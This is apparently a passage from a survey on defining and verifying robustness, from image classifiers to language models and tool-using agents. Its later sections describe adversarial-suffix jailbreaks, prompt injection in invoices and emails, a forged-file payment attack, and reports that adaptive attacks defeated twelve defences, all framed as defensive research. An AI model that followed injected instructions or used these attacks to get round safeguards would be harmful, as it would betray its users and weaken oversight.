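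Izza and Marques-Silva's mathematics is sound, but their criticism of the competition confuses robustness around one input with robustness around every input. A proof that a network is robust around one photograph remains true even if the network fails around another. They themselves define local robustness "for" a particular input, so a failure at the boundary doesn't contradict a proof of robustness at 0.7. Their criticism does apply to anyone who proves robustness at some photographs and then calls the network robust without qualification.

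The criticism of certification similarly applies to the wording of a definition quoted from earlier work, which requires a guarantee around "any input". That wording is too strong because no method can give a guarantee at a decision boundary. A certifier that can decline to give a guarantee avoids this problem, as does the abstaining network of Leino and colleagues.

Izza and Marques-Silva also reject definitions based on a fixed test set, such as the average radius, because if people knew the inputs in advance they wouldn't need machine learning. This objection is fair if the claim is only about those test inputs. But people normally use a test set as a sample to estimate what happens on new inputs, as they do for accuracy. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that such an estimate gives only a probability and assumes that new inputs follow the same distribution. Both points are true, and they are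 reasons to state the assumption along with the estimate.

They assume that every combination of input values is possible. They acknowledge that constraints on the inputs might change the picture, and say that to their knowledge research on robustness had not dealt with disallowed inputs. However, the 2019 template of Dreossi and colleagues does deal with them, by including a set of admissible inputs. Such a constraint can make the obvious definition fully workable, as it did for the production line with no parts of medium brightness. But someone then has to justify the claim that the system will never receive the excluded inputs.

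## Deciding which changes to the input count

Every definition of robustness has to specify which changed inputs a system must handle. Verification researchers usually do this with a norm and a radius, for example by including every image within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of the original. Such a neighbourhood is easy to write down, but it leaves out most of the changes a car's camera will record. If the radius is too large, the neighbourhood also includes images whose right answer has changed.

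### Why small norm-bounded changes became the default

Norm-bounded changes began as a deliberate simplification. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the standard test to an earlier paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who wanted a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this account is first-hand.

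Evaluation is easy because nobody has to label the changed images. If a person labels a photograph Stop, and no change smaller than ε can turn a stop sign into something else, then every image in the neighbourhood has the same label, and a program can check the classifier's answers against that label. The L∞ neighbourhood also suits verification tools because it sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and solvers for linear inequalities accept such limits directly.

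By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Limits of this kind are still common, for example in the 2026 verification competition.

### What a norm leaves out

Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same L2 distance from an original, although some look far more different from it than others. A change that people barely notice can also be large in every common norm. If a camera moves slightly and a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, some pixels go from black to white, so the L∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. Increasing the radius to 1 to include this shift doesn't help, because that radius includes every possible image.

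The standard rules also assume an attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faces such attackers and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and cars have to cope with signs that blow over anyway.

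A defence against small changes may give no protection against obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, every attack succeeded. They also drew a line across each image, choosing a new random angle for each try, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

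An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the system gets one wrong. Many published defences increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this easier. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs 10 attempts on average instead of 20.

In 2020, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan extended these criticisms to vehicle safety in their note on formal verification, part of the TIGARS report by Bloomfield and colleagues. They object that the neighbourhoods used in local robustness, which they call pointwise robustness, are hard to define meaningfully, that the ones researchers use are arbitrary and conservative, and that nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the answer should stay the same. They "fail to see the claim" about an autonomous system's safety that pointwise robustness could support.

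The objection about future inputs applies to every local definition, whether or not it uses a norm. Khlaaf and Ryan base their point about unrealistic attackers on Gilmer and colleagues, who criticized only research that claims a security benefit. A vehicle can encounter harmful inputs without an attacker, so the fact that an attacker could easily knock over a sign doesn't show that small changes to the input are harmless.

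Their verdict also seems slightly too strong. If engineers could show that a camera's noise never exceeds 2/255, a proof at that radius would support the claim that noise can't change the answer on the photographs they checked. But that claim would be a very small part of the case that a vehicle is safe.

### Is it a necessary minimum?

Defenders can reply that norm-bounded robustness is meant only as a minimum requirement. If two photographs look identical to everyone but a classifier labels one Stop and the other Yield, at least one of the labels must be wrong. A classifier that fails at a tiny radius has therefore made a real error, even though passing the same test shows little about its robustness overall.

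This argument works for changes too small to affect the right answer. It shows that a perfect classifier must be robust, but not that a safe car needs a robust classifier. For example, a car that stores the signs it has already detected may be safe even if its classifier sometimes fails.

The argument also doesn't establish how much ordinary accuracy is worth giving up for robustness. Goodfellow, who disagrees with his co-authors on this point, suggests estimating the conditions in which people will use the system, including how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a network trained to resist attack was better than an ordinary one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. His co-authors argue that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replies that errors can be rare among all possible inputs and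 still be easy to find, because some attacks locate them predictably.

### The same answer or the right answer

The minimum-requirement argument assumes that a small change leaves the right answer alone. If the change alters the right answer, a classifier that keeps its old answer is wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of failure that treat this case differently. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for an input x, c(x) the right answer, and x′ a changed input near x. The changed input is a failure under each definition if:

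- *Prediction change:* h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.
- *Corrupted instance:* h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier's new answer is not the right answer for the original.
- *Error region:* h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier's new answer is wrong for the changed input.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image of a 3, and someone then alters the image.

| The altered image shows | The classifier answers | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
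|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 5 | 5 | Failure | Failure | No failure |
| 5 | 3 | No failure | No failure | Failure |

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the change never alters the right answer. If the change does alter the right answer, a perfect classifier changes its answer too, so it can look fragile under the first two definitions. It has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

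Verifiers normally check one of the first two definitions, depending on whether they compare the network's answers with the original image's true label or with the network's own answer on the original. To check the error-region definition, a verifier would need the true label of every image in the neighbourhood.

The definitions can give very different results even for simple rules. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and should start only if switches 1 and 2 are on, but a program has learned that all 20 must be on. If each switch is on or off at random, the program nearly always answers No. On average, 10 switches are off, so changing its answer takes 10 flips. Making its answer wrong takes only about one flip on average, because it is enough to turn on whichever of switches 1 and 2 are off. The program therefore looks ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the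 error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind, the prediction-change distance is about half the number of switches in the learned rule, while the error-region distance is at most one more than the number in the shorter of the two rules.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for cases that fit the last row of the table in networks with strong robustness results. They used handwritten digits, the only image dataset for which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within an L∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

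Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the altered digit gave it the same new label.

| L∞ limit | Altered by | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They gave the images altered by up to 0.4 to a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, it gives the correct original label to every version within that radius. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images from the program, but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with the people on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand. The developers' proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original image's label even when people no longer saw that digit.

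An ordinary network agreed with people more often than the robust networks did about the images that had become a different digit. At a limit of 0.4, it agreed on 51% of them, compared with 8% for one network designed to resist attack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained to resist larger perturbations agreed with people less often.

This finding makes the gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured less reassuring. At a radius of 0.3, the program changed what people saw in 21 of 100 images, even though the closest two training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart, which might suggest that any radius up to about half that distance, 0.37, is safe. The gap between training digits doesn't rule out such changes because the dataset doesn't contain the digits in between.

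A limit of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so these results don't show that proofs at 8/255 cover many images whose class has changed. But the safe limit for photographs may not be much higher than 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

An ideal distance would always place an image closer to members of its own class than to members of any other. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, someone could store one correctly labelled example of each class and label every new image correctly by matching it to the nearest example. Hornischer's 2025 suggestion of using a measure of closeness that matches human perception therefore can't be carried out perfectly without solving the classification problem, though an approximation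 could still help.

### Named transformations

Engineers can instead list the changes they expect, such as rotation, blur or a change in brightness. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, write T(x; c) for the image x after a transformation with setting c, such as a rotation by c degrees. A model f is *locally safe* at x if

P(f(T(x; c))) holds for every allowed c

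where P is a check on the output. For a network that steers a car, P might require the angle to stay within t degrees of the angle for the original image. For a classifier, it might require the top label to remain among the original top k. A norm-bounded neighbourhood is the special case in which the transformation adds any perturbation up to a given size.

Every rotation of an image can be checked, even though an angle can take infinitely many values. Pixels have whole-number positions and brightness levels, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same image after rounding. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues calculate that at most 95,496 angles need checking. Their tool, VeriVis, runs the system on one representative of each group of equivalent settings. If the system passes every check, it is proven robust for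 that image and range of rotations.

The tool doesn't require knowledge of how the system works, so Pei and colleagues could use it on commercial image-recognition services as well as on networks they had copies of. Across 15 systems and 12 properties, it verified an average of 31.7% of the test images and found thousands of violations. It runs the real program, so it also avoids the gap between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounding. But the result can become out of date if the provider changes the service.

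Combining transformations quickly increases the computation this approach requires. If each of the 95,496 rotations could occur at 100 brightness levels, one photograph would produce more than 9.5 million images to check. Pei and colleagues say that larger sets, such as all the ways light and shadow could fall on an object, may allow only a probabilistic check. The 2025 verification competition included some properties with similarly concrete ranges, such as limits on changes to aircraft sensor readings.

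A named transformation is easier to discuss than a norm, but someone still has to choose its range and check that it doesn't change the right answer. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign. Rotating a photograph also differs slightly from tilting the camera, which brings new parts of the scene into view.

### Changes to a described scene

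A renderer is a program that draws an image from a description of a scene. If z lists the type of sign, its distance, the position of the sun and the density of the fog, the renderer produces an image g(z). A generative model, which is a network trained to produce images, can do the same job. The robustness property then concerns scenes instead of pixels:

for every allowed scene z′ near z, f(g(z′)) is the right answer for z′

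An unusual advantage of this definition is that the description specifies which sign is present, which gives the right answer for every changed image. A verifier can so check a version of the error-region definition without a separate definition of what a stop sign looks like. The description must still exclude fog so thick that nobody could read the sign.

If g is a network built from operations that the verifier supports, an engineer can join g and f into one network. Its inputs are a few scene settings instead of thousands of pixels, but the added layers make it larger than f alone. A conventional renderer is harder to analyse, partly because objects suddenly appear from behind others as the camera moves, so engineers may have to sample scenes instead.

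In either case, the result covers only images that g can produce. If the generated fog looks different from real fog, a proof about generated fog is weak evidence about real fog. Instead of defining a stop sign in pixels, one therefore has to check that the renderer is realistic. A few benchmarks in the 2025 verification competition already used changes in camera position, but pixel distance remained much more common.

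### What people can still recognise

None of the approaches so far gives a reason for the size of the allowed change. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the limit on experiments with people. They measure visual change with two existing image-quality scores. One detects whether people could see the change. The other, called VIF, is 1 if the changed image is as good as the original and closer to 0 if it is worse. The visual change Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise.

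About 2,000 people viewed images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. The researchers used eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each, and collected five answers per image. They estimated how large Δᵥ could get before people did significantly worse. With artificial frost on one dataset of photographs, people's accuracy held up to a Δᵥ of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91.

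Each limit leads to a requirement:

- *Correctness-preservation:* within the first limit, the system's accuracy on changed images must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- *Prediction-preservation:* within the second limit, the share of answers that stay the same must be at least as high as it is under the smallest changes.

These requirements are averages, so a system can satisfy correctness-preservation while making new errors on some images, provided it corrects as many on others. They also refer to a whole distribution of images, and the testers have only a sample. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate whether a system passes rather than prove it. A proof about one image would also be difficult, because VIF depends on statistics of the whole picture and doesn't reduce to a limit on each pixel.

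None of the 13 networks the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the shortfalls were tiny. When noise was added to the images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell by 0.45 percentage points. The test adds a margin for sampling error, about 1 point here, to the drop in accuracy and requires the total to be zero or less, so a network whose accuracy hadn't fallen at all would also have failed. The failure of all 13 networks is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between people and machines than it first appears.

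The limits apply only to similar images and tasks. On a dataset of smaller, blurrier pictures, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A driver also has more than a fifth of a second to read a sign, so a car maker would need new experiments. Still, this method gives a reason for the limit that others can examine, and a radius of 8/255 usually lacks one.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

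Any list of transformations will be incomplete. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes measuring robustness to every possible corruption as "an ill-posed problem that lacks a formal description". Researchers can do without a list by collecting a second set of real images under different conditions and comparing a classifier's accuracy on the two sets.

The comparison needs some care. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the new one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define *effective robustness* as

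ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. The researchers estimate β by fitting a curve to the results of ordinary classifiers. If classifiers that score 80% on the standard set typically score 70% on the new one, the first classifier has an effective robustness of 5 points.

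A classifier can have high effective robustness, ρ, because its standard accuracy is low. Taori and colleagues therefore also define *relative robustness*, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f is the original classifier and f′ is the classifier after an attempt to make it more robust. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

In an evaluation of 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions, robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial perturbations, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it did not help reliably. Three classifiers or groups of classifiers trained this way had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, while another classifier, trained on 300 million images, scored −0.23.

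Results on video give some support to defenders of norm-bounded training. Taori and colleagues took short runs of similar-looking frames and scored each classifier on its worst frame. Classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, meaning that they lost less accuracy between similar frames than expected. The training therefore helped with a natural change. But for one common network design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training had reduced accuracy so much that these classifiers did worse on the difficult frames than the same networks without it.

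These figures describe classifiers from 2020, and later ones would need a new estimate of β.

No verifier can prove a claim about accuracy on all future photographs, because nobody has a mathematical description of them. Testers can estimate that accuracy if the new images are a fair sample of the conditions in question. One of the video sets contains 1,109 images. If those were independent random samples, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin doesn't cover conditions missing from the sample, such as snow if every video shows dry weather.

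Effective robustness is also unsuitable as a safety requirement on its own, because it depends on the classifiers used to estimate β. If ordinary classifiers improve, a given classifier's ρ falls even though its behaviour hasn't changed. A car maker would need to set a minimum for acc₂ itself and show that the second set of images resembles the roads where people will drive the car.

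## Defining robustness for language models and AI agents

Pixel neighbourhoods work for photographs because a stop sign still looks like a stop sign after every pixel changes by 1/255. Text has no equally harmless change. Adding one word to "the movie was good" gives "the movie was not good", which reverses the correct label. Attackers also don't need to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden request doesn't care if the message looks odd.

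The outputs are also harder to handle. A language model reads a text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore get a different response each time, so it is unclear what "the answer stays the same" means. Many responses may be acceptable, and somebody has to decide which ones.

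*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general formula:

robustness(f) = 1 − the highest Risk(a, f) over all admissible attacks a

The risk depends on which outputs count as undesirable, and that depends on what the attacker wants. The formula becomes a specification only when someone has defined the attacks and the undesirable outputs. Researchers have mostly done this for one kind of change at a time.

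### Word substitutions

The closest relative of the image definition uses an embedding, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, apply to text the maximum safe radius that Ruan and colleagues used for images. For a text x and a classifier N, it is the largest ε for which

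N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in Ball(x, ε)

Ball(x, ε) contains every input made by moving the number lists of certain chosen words by at most ε and leaving the other words unchanged. As with images, the exact radius is too hard to compute, so La Malfa and colleagues prove a lower limit and search for an upper one. For some film reviews, the lower limit was larger than the width of the whole embedding space, so no replacement of a single word could change the label. This is reassuring for a long review that repeats its verdict, but for a one-line review it would mean that the label does not depend on the word that expresses the verdict.

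La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this kind of definition suits language badly:

- Almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word at all, so a failure that nobody could type can spoil a proof.
- "Good" and "bad" often lie close together, because people use them in similar sentences.
- "An enjoyable thriller" lies outside the neighbourhood of "the movie was good", although a reader would label both as positive.

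Restricting the ball to real words solves only the problem of points that aren't words. The 2020 proofs are also about small classifiers, which are far simpler than current language models.

### Paraphrases and negations

A definition can instead refer to meaning. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), for example, counts invariance to "semantically equivalent changes in prompt wording" as a form of robustness. One exact version would be

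Pr[Y and Y′ give the same answer] ≥ 1 − δ for every paraphrase x′ of x

where Y and Y′ are responses to x and x′. Random sampling makes this stricter than it looks. If a model answers a yes-or-no question Yes with probability 0.6, two runs on the *same* prompt agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With δ = 0.1, it fails before anyone has reworded the question. A model can also pass by giving the same wrong answer every time. And someone has to decide which prompts are paraphrases and which responses give the same answer.

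La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own definition, semantic robustness, measures correctness instead of consistency. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set of variants. The model is robust to R at s if

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

Here p is the model's overall performance on the task, E[p′] is its average performance on the variants, and τ is the tolerance. If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the model must average at least 0.85 on the variants. The rule might paraphrase a review, which keeps the correct label the same, or negate it, which reverses the label. This definition can therefore require the answer to change, as the error-region definition for images can.

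La Malfa and Kwiatkowska assume an *oracle* that always gives the right label for each variant and rejects any text that doesn't fit the task. No such oracle exists, so people check the variants, or researchers generate them from templates whose labels they already know.

### Text added to a prompt

Kumar and colleagues avoid questions of meaning by limiting how much text an attacker may add. They start with a prompt P that a model should refuse. If the attacker can add up to d tokens at the end, the neighbourhood is

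{P + α : |α| ≤ d}

where α is any sequence of tokens and |α| is its length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20, this set contains more than 10⁹⁰ prompts, but their method, *erase-and-check*, covers all of them with 21 checks. It removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It passes the full prompt and each shortened one to a filter, which labels prompts harmful or safe, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If an attacker has added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens removed is the original prompt. Therefore

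share of altered harmful prompts rejected ≥ share of original harmful prompts the filter recognises

One filter, built on the language model Llama 2, detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and another, a small classifier trained for the purpose, detected all 120 in its test set. Each filter is guaranteed to detect at least the same share of those prompts after an attack.

The guarantee covers the filter's label for the prompt, not the model's response. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because the original prompt is then no longer among the shortened versions. A filter that labeled everything harmful would get a perfect certificate, so the error rate on safe prompts also matters. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two versions of the filter correctly passed about 97% and 98% of safe prompts.

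The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. For a 50-token prompt that may include six added tokens, the method needs 7 checks if they are all at the end, 286 if they form one block anywhere, and about 18 million if they may be scattered. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with the small classifier, allowing for six scattered tokens raised the average time per prompt from 0.01 to 28 seconds.

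### The probability of an unacceptable response

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and examine the responses. In Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, the quantity to bound is

P = Σ μ(s), summed over all complete responses s that satisfy Φ

where μ(s) is the probability that the model produces s, and Φ is a program that judges whether a response is acceptable. A prompt is *safe* if P is at least some threshold τ and *risky* otherwise.

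The simplest way to estimate P is to sample responses. If none of 1,000 responses is unacceptable, a standard 99% confidence interval for the probability of an unacceptable response runs from 0 to about 0.5%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the lower limit stays at zero until an unacceptable response appears, which may take a huge number of samples.

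BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses the probabilities that the model computes. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.05. The remaining 0.25 belongs to responses it hasn't yet classified, so P lies between 0.70 and 0.95. If τ = 0.99, the prompt is certainly risky, but if τ = 0.90, we can't yet tell whether it is.

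The tool can thus prove risk early, but to prove safety at τ = 0.99 it must find acceptable responses that make up 99% of the probability. For long responses, that probability may be spread over an enormous number of texts. The main reported results therefore concern risk. On five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, BEAVER proved risk for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did. Nazeri and colleagues' method steers the search towards harmful responses and gives only a lower limit on their probability, so it can never show that a prompt is safe.

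BEAVER's limits are for a model run at temperature 1, so they don't automatically apply when a company uses another setting. The *temperature* setting controls how often software picks less probable tokens. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Testers can also sample prompts, to cover more than one. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a claim that responses are safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. As with other probabilistic definitions, the weakness is that this is an average, and an attacker can keep using the worst prompt.

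### The judge of outputs

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to the chosen Φ. If Φ searches for banned words, the proof covers only banned words. Φ can also be another language model, as long as it always returns the same result for the same response.

Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once part of a response is harmful, nothing that follows can make it acceptable. This assumption fits a response that leaks a password, but it fits less well when a response states a dangerous myth in order to correct it. BEAVER evaluates only complete responses, so it doesn't need this assumption.

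A judge's errors can be included in the claim if someone has measured them. Let q be the share of responses that the judge flags, and m the share of unacceptable responses that it misses. The flagged responses include a fraction 1 − m of the unacceptable ones, so

true share of unacceptable responses ≤ q/(1 − m)

If the judge flags 1% of outputs and misses 10% of failures, the true failure rate is at most about 1.1%. If it misses 90% of failures, the true rate could be 10%.

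*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows how to bound the miss rate of a language model judge that screens inputs for attacks. If the judge misses none of 300 labelled attacks, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the developers tried 20 versions of the judge's instructions on those attacks and kept the best, the bound rises to about 2%, because one version might have done well by luck. These bounds apply only to attacks that resemble the labelled sample, and someone looking for attacks the judge misses will produce a different sample.

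### Agents and the source of a text

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a payment system. It reads messages and web pages that strangers wrote, and it may follow instructions in them as if they came from the user. This is called *prompt injection*. To prove that a model never does this, a verifier would need a definition of an instruction and of obeying one. Engineers can avoid both by stating a property of the whole system:

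Actions(t, u) = Actions(t, u′)

Here t is the trusted input, such as the user's request, and u and u′ are any two untrusted inputs, however different. If the equation always holds, untrusted text can't change which actions the agent takes. Computer scientists call this *noninterference*, one of a family of properties about information flow, meaning which inputs can influence which outputs. The definition requires only a reliable record of where each piece of text came from, not a measure of distance between u and u′ or a judge of harmfulness.

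CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the design. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. A planning model reads only the request and writes a short program to open the invoice, extract the amount, and pay that amount into the plumber's saved account. A separate, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but can't use tools. Instructions hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads them.

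Attackers could still change the payment amount. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. A policy could, for example, forbid payments whose amount comes from an untrusted document. That would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from paying a legitimate invoice.

### From a design to a theorem

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and they found leaks. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to True and changes it to False only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable never changes, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret. If the program then sends an email only when "rich" is True, the email reveals that the balance is high. Information also leaks through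 the loop that restarts a failed program, because CaMeL doesn't track it there.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and every operation passes the labels on. They then proved a version of noninterference for all programs in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Because models respond at random, the theorem compares probabilities. It also lets untrusted text affect whether a run finishes. Consider three untrusted texts that lead to these outcomes:

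| Untrusted text | Agent pays | Agent doesn't pay | Run doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Two rows are *compatible* if we can choose probabilities for the finished outcomes that add up to at most 1 and are each at least as high as the matching probabilities in both rows. A and B are compatible because 0.6 and 0.4 meet these conditions. B and C are not, because the probabilities would have to be at least 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The theorem guarantees that if two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, the probabilities of the results labelled trusted are compatible. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the agent, but can't change its probabilities from B to C.

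The proof holds even if the model follows injected instructions, but it assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and makes sensitive tools, such as payments, refuse untrusted values. An assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, would have to support those assumptions separately.

Some tasks can't satisfy noninterference. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file *should* affect the payment. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The risk is small if there are few possible values. An attacker who can only influence which of eight categories an email falls into controls at most three bits of information. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing untrusted data can't expose secrets.

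### Results and costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, with "comparable task performance". Garby and colleagues got worse results when they reran CaMeL three times on each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks. The table gives their results for CaMeL and for Randori, their own agent written in LLMbda, both using the language model MiMo-v2.5.

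| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori, no endorsement | 26 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, with endorsement | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, from 15 to 8 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace-chat tasks.

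The table also shows that CaMeL resisted nearly all the attacks with its policy checks off. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use, so writing the plan first is usually enough to stop it. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that the checks justify their drawbacks. The better reason to use them is that attackers can adapt to a defence, which a benchmark with fixed attacks doesn't test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

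Across three language models, Randori with endorsement resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent did as the user asked and made the payment the new contents described. No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, so preventing this attack requires either judging the content or banning such tasks.

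### Is noninterference too strict?

Dongol argues that noninterference is the wrong requirement for many useful agents. He considers a calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when the user is free. A stranger's email affects what the assistant sends, and the reply reveals private data, but the user wants both to happen. Endorsement and similar exceptions can permit this, but someone has to write them for each task.

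His alternative, *relative security*, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or blocks each tool call, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if

any two values of the user's data that an attacker can tell apart through the agent can also be told apart through the reference agent

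Suppose an email instructs the agent to send the user's calendar, and it does. This is not a violation, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the email gets the agent to include a password-reset code in its reply, that is a violation, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

Dongol proved that one defence always works within his model: when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. If the monitor instead withdraws the messaging tool only after the agent has read an email and then a secret, an injection in the email can send the secret first. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. In another of his examples, the user approves the exact text of each reply. That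 agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who can also see when they are sent. A security claim therefore has to specify what the attacker can observe, much as a robustness claim about images has to specify a norm.

Relative security covers only leaks, so an injection that makes an agent delete the user's files without revealing anything doesn't violate it. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies the definition, so developers must also test whether the agent completes its tasks. The definition doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, because it requires a plan that exists before the agent reads any untrusted text.

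## What standards and law say robustness is

A company that has to convince a customer or a regulator that its system is robust needs a definition both sides accept. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint definitions, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for some systems. None of these texts requires a specific property that a verifier could check, although one of the standards gives an example of such a property. They leave the details to the company that builds the system, but differ in how firmly they require the company to document them.

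### "Under any circumstances"

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines a robust AI system as one that can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, these include hardware failures as well as changes to the input.

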